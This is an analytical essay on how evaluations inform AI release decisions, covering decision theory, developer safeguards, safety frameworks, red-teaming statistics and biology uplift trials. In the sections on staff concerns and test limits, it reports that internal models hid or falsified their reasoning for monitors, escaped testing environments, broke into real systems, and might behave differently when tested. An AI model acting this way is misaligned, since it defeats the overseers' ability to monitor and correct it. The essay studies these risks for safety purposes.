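*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) shows that one decision-maker values all information at least as much as another if and only if the first faces the same decision as the second plus a separate one, and its payoff is the sum of the payoffs from both.

*Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (De Lara, 2025) gives the example of a diner choosing a starter at an unfamiliar restaurant. If the diner can also order a dessert, any information about the restaurant becomes at least as valuable as before, because it can now improve two choices. If the diner can have a dessert only *instead of* a starter, information may become less valuable, because a dessert might be so clearly the best choice that reviews of the starters no longer matter.

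The countermeasure is a separate decision of this kind. Suppose the developer decides whether to release its model and, independently, whether to pay for defences. Defences are worth paying for when the risk is above 2%, and an open release is worthwhile only when the risk is below 1%, so the developer would never do both. It therefore chooses as it would if its three options were to release, withhold, or withhold with defences. At a prior of 5%, the test is worth 2.65 units for the release decision and 0.51 for the decision about defences, which add up to the 3.16 in the table.

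This works only if the payoffs can simply be added together. In practice, defences would probably be more valuable if the developer released the model than if it withheld it, and the two decisions would then interact.

A guarded release is an alternative to the existing options. De Lara concludes that merely extending the set of options allows "no systematic comparison" of the value of information before and after the change.

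### Small pieces of news

Many evaluations change the estimated risk only slightly. In the insurance example, information like this was worthless to an owner well below the threshold, most valuable to one exactly at it, and slightly valuable to one who could adjust the amount of cover. De Lara and Gossner call these decision-makers *confident*, *undecided* and *flexible*, and prove that the same pattern holds for other decisions.

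A flexible developer could set the openness of its release anywhere from 0% to 100%. Suppose the harm is proportional to openness, but the benefit is proportional to its square root, because the developer opens up the most valuable uses first. At 25% openness, the release would produce half of the full benefit and a quarter of the full harm. The best choice is full openness when the risk is below 0.5%, and gradually less openness as the risk rises above that.

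The next table shows the value, in payoff units, of learning whether the risk is 0.1 percentage points higher or lower than expected, when both are equally likely.

| Options | Prior of 1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or withhold | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Release, guarded release or withhold | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Any level of openness | 0.026 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 |

When a developer can choose from a continuous range of options, small news always has some value at these priors, but very little. At a prior of 5%, the news is worth 0.0002 units, about 1/50,000 of the benefit of releasing a safe model. It is worth far more to a developer who has only two options and is undecided between them.

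The same holds for the full test. The test's EVSI for the developer with continuous options is 0, 4.57, 2.48 and 1.11 at the four priors. At 1% and 5%, the test is worth less to this developer than to one who can only release or withhold. At 0.1%, it is still useless because an alarm raises the risk to only 0.45%, where full openness remains best.

The value of an evaluation also depends on the kind of evidence it produces. De Lara and Gossner compare two ways information can arrive over time. In the first, the decision-maker observes a steady stream of noisy evidence, and each piece moves the estimate slightly. A very short period of observation is worth almost nothing to a confident decision-maker. For a flexible one, its value is proportional to its length. For an undecided one, the value per minute keeps growing as the period gets shorter, because even the first small piece of evidence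 breaks the tie.

In the second, observation usually finds nothing but has a small chance of producing a discovery that changes the estimate a lot. A short period of observation can then be valuable even to a confident decision-maker, if one discovery would change the decision. This suggests that a developer who is far from any switching point should prefer tests that might produce one dramatic result. For example, an expert trying to get complete instructions for a weapon out of a model may find nothing for days, but one success could stop a release, while another small set of multiple-choice questions probably couldn't.

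### Choosing among several treatments

Doctors, too, often have more than two options, and medical statisticians have extended decision curves to cover them. Chalkou, Vickers and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Curve Analysis for Personalized Treatment Choice between Multiple Options*, give each treatment its own threshold, which is the smallest reduction in risk that would make the treatment worth taking. A drug with severe side effects has a higher threshold than a mild one. The net benefit of a strategy is then:

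net benefit = reduction in the rate of bad outcomes − sum over treatments of (share of patients who get the treatment × its threshold)

This approach has been applied to three drugs for multiple sclerosis, with data from three trials. The bad outcome is a relapse within two years. Natalizumab is the most effective drug on average but can cause a fatal brain disease, so its threshold is 20%, compared with 10% for the safer drugs, dimethyl fumarate and glatiramer acetate. A prediction model recommends one of the drugs, or none, based on each patient's risk of relapse.

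| Strategy | Relapse rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 53% | 0 |
| Glatiramer acetate for everyone | 36% | 0.07 |
| Dimethyl fumarate for everyone | 31% | 0.12 |
| Natalizumab for everyone | 28% | 0.05 |
| Follow the prediction model | 23% | 0.17 |

The model does best because it recommends natalizumab only to the patients who benefit most from it, 740 of the 2,000. It recommends dimethyl fumarate to 1,251 and no drug to the other 9. It never recommends glatiramer acetate, which has the same threshold as dimethyl fumarate but prevents fewer relapses. Giving glatiramer acetate to everyone is also not the best strategy at any combination of thresholds that Chalkou and colleagues examined, so only three of the four options are ever worth choosing in these data.

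With other thresholds, the model can lose its advantage. If the threshold is 25% for natalizumab and 20% for the other two drugs, giving everyone dimethyl fumarate is better than following the model, by the equivalent of 0.2 relapses per 100 patients. If all the thresholds are high enough, treating no one is best. Chalkou and colleagues conclude that the model needs to improve before they could recommend it. A doctor with one drug that suits almost everyone has little use for a prediction, like the AI developer with a nearly perfect safeguard.

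The study also shows that finer options are harder to evaluate. To estimate how well the model's advice works, the researchers could use only the 652 patients who happened to have received the treatment the model would have chosen. Only 4 of these patients were on a placebo, so the estimated relapse rate for patients whom the model would leave untreated is based on those 4 people. At some lower thresholds, the researchers couldn't calculate the model's net benefit at all. Every added option divides the same data into smaller groups, and AI developers have far less data than these researchers did.

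Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, address a related problem in which doctors use one risk score for several decisions about the same patient, such as whether to prescribe statins against heart disease and whether to recommend a lifestyle programme. Simply adding the net benefits of the two decisions would be wrong, because a true positive is worth more for one than for the other. If the lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins do, its net benefit should count half as much.

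For a range of possible interventions, they weight each threshold by its "importance". A threshold's importance is high only if treating an ill patient does a lot of good and treating a healthy one does a lot of harm. In their example, one group of patients has a threshold of 10% and another has a threshold of 11%. The decision hardly matters for the first group but is a matter of life and death for the second, so a plain average of the net benefits at the two thresholds would be misleading.

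Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the method on two models of heart disease risk. For general care short of statins, they gave the most weight to thresholds just below 10%, where they expected doctors to intervene most intensively. The model with many predictors achieved the equivalent of 8.2 correctly managed high-risk patients per 100 people, and the simpler model 7.7. They recommend reporting such totals alongside the decision curve, because a single number can hide that different models are best for different decisions.

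Their weights serve the same purpose as the stakes in the developer's example. How much a switching point matters depends on what the decision-maker gains or loses by being on the wrong side of it, so counting switching points doesn't show how much a prediction is worth.

### What remains of the second premise

The guarded release lends some support to the second premise in the argument for fine-grained options, that with coarse options, few changes in the estimated risk change the response. With two options, the test could change the developer's decision at priors from 0.22% to 7.5%. Adding the guarded release widens this range to 0.07% to 38%.

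The nearly perfect safeguard also gives the developer three options and two switching points, but it has the opposite effect. With it, the test can change the decision only at priors between 0.002% and 0.08% or between 69% and 99%, where few developers would doubt what to do. The number of options is therefore a poor guide to whether a test will change the response.

The premise also overlooks developers who are close to their only switching point. Coarse options are no obstacle for them, and adding a compromise option may make the test much less valuable even though it leaves the developer better off. It would be more accurate to say that a test is useless if no switching point lies between the prior and the risk estimates its results can produce. Coarse options make this more likely for a developer who starts far from the switching point, but they don't guarantee it.

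A developer in that position needs only one new option to make the test useful, provided that the option loses less than 72 units if the model is dangerous for every unit it gains if the model is safe. The limit is 72 because an all-clear lowers the risk from a prior of 10% to 1.37%, where the odds of danger are 1 to 72. An open release loses 99 units for every unit gained, which is slightly over the limit. The guarded release loses about 13, so adding it would make the test useful.

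## What responses AI developers have and how they have used them

Developers have many options between an open release and no release. By the end of 2026 they could block requests on dangerous topics, check who their users were, limit what a model could do, or slow a model's progress at several points between training and public launch. Their evaluations are useful for release decisions to the extent that the results affect which of these measures they choose.

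### The responses available at the end of 2026

The table covers a model that runs on the developer's own computers. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Response | Effect on benefit | Effect on harm | Speed | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a topic | Small loss, mostly to legitimate work on that topic | Large cut, unless attackers get round the filter | Days to retrain, months to build | Yes |
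| Identity checks and trusted access | Loses users who can't or won't pass the checks | Large cut in misuse by strangers, little effect on stolen accounts | Minutes to bar a user, weeks to vet a group | Yes |
| Limits on features or usage | Loses the heaviest and most autonomous uses | Slows attacks that need many attempts or special tools | Hours | Yes |
| Staged release | Postpones most of it | Limits early harm and gives time to notice it | At once | Yes, except for harm already done |
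| Delay | Postpones all of it | Postpones harm, and reduces it only if defences improve in the meantime | At once | Yes, but the lost time is gone |
| Internal use only | Keeps what staff gain, loses what customers would gain | Prevents misuse by customers, but not theft or harmful acts by the model itself | At once | Yes |
| Withholding from everyone, including staff | Loses all of it | Leaves only theft | At once | Yes |
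| Halt to training | Postpones or loses the next model | Prevents harm from a model that doesn't exist yet | At once | Yes, though rivals may catch up |

A developer gives up most of these options if it publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model. Other people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

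Some filters are narrow. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic began to block research into new ways of breaking widely used encryption. Three days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the change should affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions with its Opus models. The filter may also block honest work in number theory and complexity theory, so the burden falls on a small group. It applies even to customers whom Anthropic has verified for security work.

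Developers usually combine several measures. In October 2024 Anthropic set out a plan with four layers:

- Access controls would fit the safeguards to each group of users. Anthropic could relax them for a partner after checking that the partner was trustworthy and its project beneficial.
- Real-time classifiers would score each prompt, and each answer as the model wrote it.
- Slower classifiers would look again afterwards. A cheap model could scan everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger one.
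- Staff would look for new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards, and retrain the classifiers against them.

A developer with a system like this can tighten one layer and leave the others alone.

Unlike the other responses, delay achieves little by itself. Suppose the developer in the running example doesn't have a working misuse filter yet. Waiting for one would reduce the value of a guarded release from +7 to +6 if the model is safe, and the loss if it is dangerous would still be 93. At a 5% risk, waiting is worth about 1 unit, compared with 0 for withholding the model permanently. At a 0.1% risk, waiting is worth 5.9 units and an open release today is worth 9, so the developer shouldn't wait.

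Governments can make some of these decisions in place of the developer. The White House paused an AI deployment in June 2026, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #173*.

### Claude Opus 4 and stricter safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into packages called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger protection against the theft of model weights, and classifiers meant to keep attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical and biological weapons.

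Anthropic's tests didn't settle which package of safeguards Opus 4 needed. In one trial described in the model's system card, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the possibility that any earlier model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It couldn't rule that out for Opus 4, but it hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold either.

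Anthropic could have released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2, released it under ASL-3, or held it back for more tests. It chose ASL-3 as a precaution. On the same day it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

A clearly lower score would probably have changed the decision, since Sonnet 4 got the lighter safeguards. A somewhat higher score would probably have kept the same safeguards but made them a requirement instead of a precaution. Only evidence that the model needed the next level, ASL-4, would have put the release in doubt, and Anthropic had ruled out that need.

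In February 2026, Anthropic judged that putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place had not placed an unreasonable burden on its operations. A safeguard that imposes little burden has a low threshold probability, so a developer should apply it well before it is sure that the safeguard is needed.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover. A company that writes its own package of safeguards can therefore change a single component, even if its policy presents the package as a unit.

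OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, partly because cases like Opus 4 had become normal. Under the original 2023 policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold would trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic had hoped that these crossings would also provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it.

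Anthropic's models came to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity" and used biology as its example. The company also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

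A quick test loses most of its value once nearly every model passes it. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones pass a test of biological knowledge. A pass then raises the estimated risk that a model is dangerous from 5% to only 5.5%. A fail would lower it to 0.5%, which is useful, but only about one model in ten would fail.

A developer in this position may still know what to do. In the running example, the guarded release is the best choice at any risk between 0.33% and 7%, so a developer that can't tell 1% from 5% should choose it either way. Anthropic did much the same when it applied the relevant safeguards to models whose risk was unclear. The ambiguity was a bigger problem outside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking the rest of the industry to act.

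The same difficulty arose with AI research. Earlier that month, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research and development, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so its decision to write one did not depend on this uncertain result.

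### What the current frameworks trigger

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy replaced tiered safety levels with a request for a strong argument that a model is safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, explains that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what a good argument looks like.

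Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, with two lists of measures for each. The first list contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains stricter measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone, because less careful companies might overtake one that stopped to meet them.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
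|---|---|
| A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats |
| Staff or institutions rely heavily on a model that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects | Publish its capabilities, its tendencies and the overall risk, and describe how the company monitors it |
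| A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress | Carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test the model's alignment systematically |

None of the planned measures in the table would halt release or training. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It has separately committed to follow the stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

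The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two capability levels in each area. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews whether each model's safeguards are sufficient, so OpenAI can choose different safeguards for each model.

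The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one or two "critical capability levels" in each area of risk. When a model reaches one, the company considers how well it must protect the model's weights from theft. It also selects safeguards for that model and prepares a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Managers review the safety case before general release.

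All three frameworks have few levels and many possible responses at each level. Anthropic has come closest to a fixed package of responses, and it still uses one for known chemical and biological weapons. Counting the levels would make the companies' options look much coarser than they are. It would also overstate how much the levels determine, because staff make most of the choice afterwards, when they judge whether particular safeguards are good enough.

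### A threshold crossed by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research illustrates how little it may matter whether a result is above or below a threshold. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the policy defines as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the outside evaluator that reviewed the claim, calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

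On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

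Anthropic's options ranged from continuing as before to stopping the use of AI in its own research. After the determination, it said it was still working out the implications. Its planned measures for this threshold were partly under way by then, and it had launched the security research projects by April. A finding of 1.9 instead of 2 would therefore probably have changed Anthropic's statements to investors more than its actions.

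More precise evidence might have been hard to obtain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as having high cyber capability. This was again a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. OpenAI made the model widely available with extra safeguards, and set up a trusted-access programme in which security professionals could verify their identity to get fuller use of its cyber abilities.

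Two months later, Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's biological test results were mixed, but its cyber results were striking and included taking over AISI's simulated network. Anthropic could have offered the model to everyone with classifiers in place, or kept it for its own staff. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software.

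This option reduces harm and also has the benefit of finding weaknesses before attackers get similar models. That second benefit is largest if the model is dangerous, so the option is more like the countermeasure in the running example than like a random 10% release.

Anthropic had made the previous model, Opus 4.6, generally available, so weaker cyber results would probably have led to a wider release of the new one. But a commentator in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* suggested that running costs were also holding the new model back. Anthropic had described it as very expensive to serve and wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. If cost was an obstacle, the model might not have been released to the public that spring even after a reassuring evaluation.

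By November 2026 Anthropic could give users different levels of access to the same model, as it did with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If an evaluation found a new danger in one field, Anthropic could add a filter to Fable, the public version, while approved users of Mythos kept their access. Anthropic can also restrict both versions at once, as it did with the cryptography filter.

### The delays of November 2026

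On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed work on its next model by at least six weeks. Reports differed on what it had postponed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay to a public release. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph from Amodei's essay about pretraining, the first large stage of a model's training, which moved from November to January.

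Amodei mentioned two other delays in a passage that Johnson quotes. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

These decisions relied on evidence in different ways. No test of the next model's capabilities could have prompted the delay to pretraining, because the model didn't exist yet. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident or concern prompted it either. Amodei wanted more secure weights and better alignment before training began. The company could have made these improvements while training on schedule, or delayed training for longer. Its progress by January could still affect the length of the delay, which Amodei has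 said may be extended if progress is unsatisfactory.

The pause in general releases, by contrast, followed directly from Anthropic's finding that its classifiers were below the standard it thought more capable models required. A better result would probably have let the releases go ahead. Because classifiers are a safeguard, this fits the earlier calculation that once a developer is sure a model is capable, testing its safeguards is more valuable than testing its capabilities.

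Outsiders have trouble judging how much the pretraining delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement, so investors didn't seem to regard the delay as a serious loss.

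Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models across the industry. Such a wait restricts only this internal use, and it gives testers time to find problems before a model can affect its successor.

Critics considered all of this far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. They disagree mainly about what a delay can achieve. A six-week delay would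 remove much of the risk with little sacrifice if that is enough time to fix the known weaknesses, but would only postpone the danger if the fixes take years.

### Models that staff consider unsafe to release

A week before Amodei's announcement, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Researchers also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.

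Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, but others weren't convinced. When Mills asked the companies, OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

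The running example can illustrate Anthropic's point. Suppose that internal use provides 2 of the 10 units of benefit if the model is safe, and that misuse by customers accounts for 95% of the loss from a dangerous release. Keeping the model internal then reduces that loss from 990 to 49.5. This makes internal use better than either open release or withholding the model from everyone when the risk is between about 0.8% and 3.9%.

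But if half of the loss comes from what the model itself might do, internal use still risks losing 495 units for a gain of only 2, so it is never the best option. The developer should release the model if the risk is below 1%, and withhold it even from its own staff if the risk is above 1%.

Johnson writes that over the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly covers unreleased models and includes a process for reviewing models before staff start to use them.

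Mills's report does not make clear how much any single evaluation influenced these decisions. The employees' fears seem to rest on many observations, including incidents and failures of control. Strong evidence that the controls worked might ease these fears, but a reassuring capability test would do little, because nobody doubts that the models are capable.

### Whether finer options or better tests would have helped more

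A better test of biological capability would have had limited value for the release of Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had safeguards that were manageable to apply and suitable whether the model was somewhat below or somewhat above the threshold. If more accurate evidence had shown that the model was harmless, Anthropic could have avoided wrongly blocking some users' requests. More limited sets of safeguards, such as the biological classifiers without the extra security, would also have reduced the burden slightly.

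Better tests could have done more to persuade others. Anthropic complained that the zone of ambiguity kept it from making a strong public case for collective action, and an extra classifier setting wouldn't have helped with that. The tests would also have to be faster, because even a clear result from the laboratory trial would have been of limited use if newer models had already overtaken the one it tested.

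The paused releases of autumn 2026 are the best evidence for the claim that developers lack good options. Anthropic had models ready and knew how it wanted to release them, but the filter wasn't good enough. The company needed a better safeguard, and then a test of that safeguard that it could trust. Further capability tests would not have solved this problem. In the running example, a developer with a 10% prior gains nothing from adding either the guarded release or the test alone, but gains 4.11 units from adding both.

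The models in Mills's report pose a harder version of the same problem. If a model can mislead its testers, a developer can't fully trust a result that shows its safeguards working. Adding more grades of access would help little while every grade depends on those safeguards. According to Ortutay, Amodei's preferred legislation would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A regulator applying such a rule would need evidence about both capability and safeguards, and for the most advanced models, evidence about safeguards is now scarcer.

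## How precisely evaluations estimate risk

The last premise in the argument for fine-grained options is that real evaluations seldom change the estimated risk much. The test in the running example changed it a lot, from 5% to either 0.65% or 19.1%, but only because its sensitivity was assumed to be 90% and its specificity 80%. Developers almost never publish these figures for their own tests.

Weak evidence limits how many response options a developer can use well, even though more options might seem helpful because a small change in the risk estimate could then change the response.

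### Calibration and discrimination

Risk estimates are calibrated if, among the releases that a developer gives a 1% risk, about 1% are dangerous. *Discrimination*, which the AUC measures, is the ability to give dangerous models higher estimates than safe ones. If 5% of a developer's models were dangerous and it gave every model a risk of 5%, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. The developer would respond to every model in the same way, however many options it had.

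The developer that can set the openness of a release anywhere from 0% to 100% has a similar problem, because the test has only two results and so the developer uses only two settings. At a prior of 5%, the best settings are 59% after an all-clear and 0.05% after an alarm. The developer gains 2.94 units on average, compared with 2.92 if it could choose only between 59% openness and withholding.

A test with more grades helps only if the grades indicate different levels of risk. Suppose a score of 7 out of 10 is only slightly stronger evidence of danger than a score of 6. Both scores then lead to almost the same risk estimate, so preparing a separate response for each would be wasted effort.

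Poor calibration leads a developer to the wrong option. If the risk after an all-clear were really 2% instead of 0.65%, a release at 59% openness would lose 4.1 units on average instead of gaining 3.8.

### How many clean trials an all-clear needs

Red-teaming means attacking a model to see whether it will produce something harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how many attacks must fail before a developer can rely on the result. The regulator mentioned earlier, with even prior odds and L = 100, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which means the result must be 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one.

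The calculation compares an unsafe model, which produces harmful output in a share p of trials, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n for the unsafe model and (1 − p/2)^n for the acceptable one. So for a completely clean result:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

If p is 1%, each clean trial multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99 / 0.995, or about 0.995, so the regulator needs 915 clean trials to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. If p is 0.01%, each clean trial reduces the odds by about a hundredth as much, and the regulator needs 92,097.

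The table adds the developer from the running example, who has a prior of 5% and a threshold of 1%. The last column shows how often an unsafe model would pass a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Clean trials needed from even odds | Clean trials needed from a 5% prior | Chance that an unsafe model passes 520 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
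| 1% | 915 | 328 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 3,299 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 33,012 | 94.9% |

The numbers depend on what failure rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable model never failed, 459 clean trials would be enough in the top row instead of 915. They are also correct only if the trials are independent, but many test sets contain families of similar prompts. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

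Telling apart two models with similar failure rates is even harder. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 23%. A developer that planned different responses to these two failure rates would often pick the wrong one.

A skilled attacker can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In the paper's example, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine, which would lower the risk in the running example from 5% to 0.6%. If the same campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the risk only to 3.4%. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a red team's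 failure reassuring.

These campaign figures are illustrative. To measure the first, a developer would have to run the campaign on a model already known to have the dangerous capability, which few developers report doing.

### Tests that underestimate a model

Capability tests tend to give a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded if the testers had found the right approach.

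*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 people with little experience of biology on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than the people using them did, so more practised users might have gained more.

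A model may also behave differently in testing and in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that testers who see only a model's outputs can't reliably estimate its risk if its harmful behaviour depends on conditions that are rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that developers test almost entirely in dry weather and then sell to someone who lives in a snowy region. Testers would have the same problem with a model that could recognise when it was being tested, and running more tests of the same kind would add little.

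Both problems make the estimated risk too low. A developer can compensate by adding a safety margin, but it has to choose the size by judgement.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

As models improve, many tests stop distinguishing between them because nearly every new model passes, as happened with the quick biology tests behind Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity". Developers then rely on evidence that is slower to collect or more subjective. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic's conclusion that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

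Anthropic has also raised its threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may meet the old description but don't meet the new one. A higher threshold can restore a clear answer for a while, but it doesn't make the tests more precise.

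MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* for Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that the verdict on this threshold depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Developers are also writing harder automated tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have seen the answers. But with so few results, the test is much better at distinguishing a strong model from a weak one than at distinguishing two strong models.

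### Trials with human participants

The largest public trial of whether language models help people with hands-on laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, with almost no instructions, to attempt tasks like those needed to build a virus. Half could use the best models then available, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other half had only the internet.

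Only 4 of the 77 participants with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. But participants with models got further on most of the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

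A result of 4 in 77 is strong evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete the core tasks without a model. If models raised this to 25%, the result would be about 50,000 times less likely than if they made no difference. If models raised it to 10%, the result would be only about three times less likely. So the trial could justify a decision that depends on whether uplift is fivefold or absent, but not one that depends on whether it is twofold or absent.

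Its relevance to newer models is less clear. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks, which involved choosing pieces of DNA and joining them together. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with models as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded at the task, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

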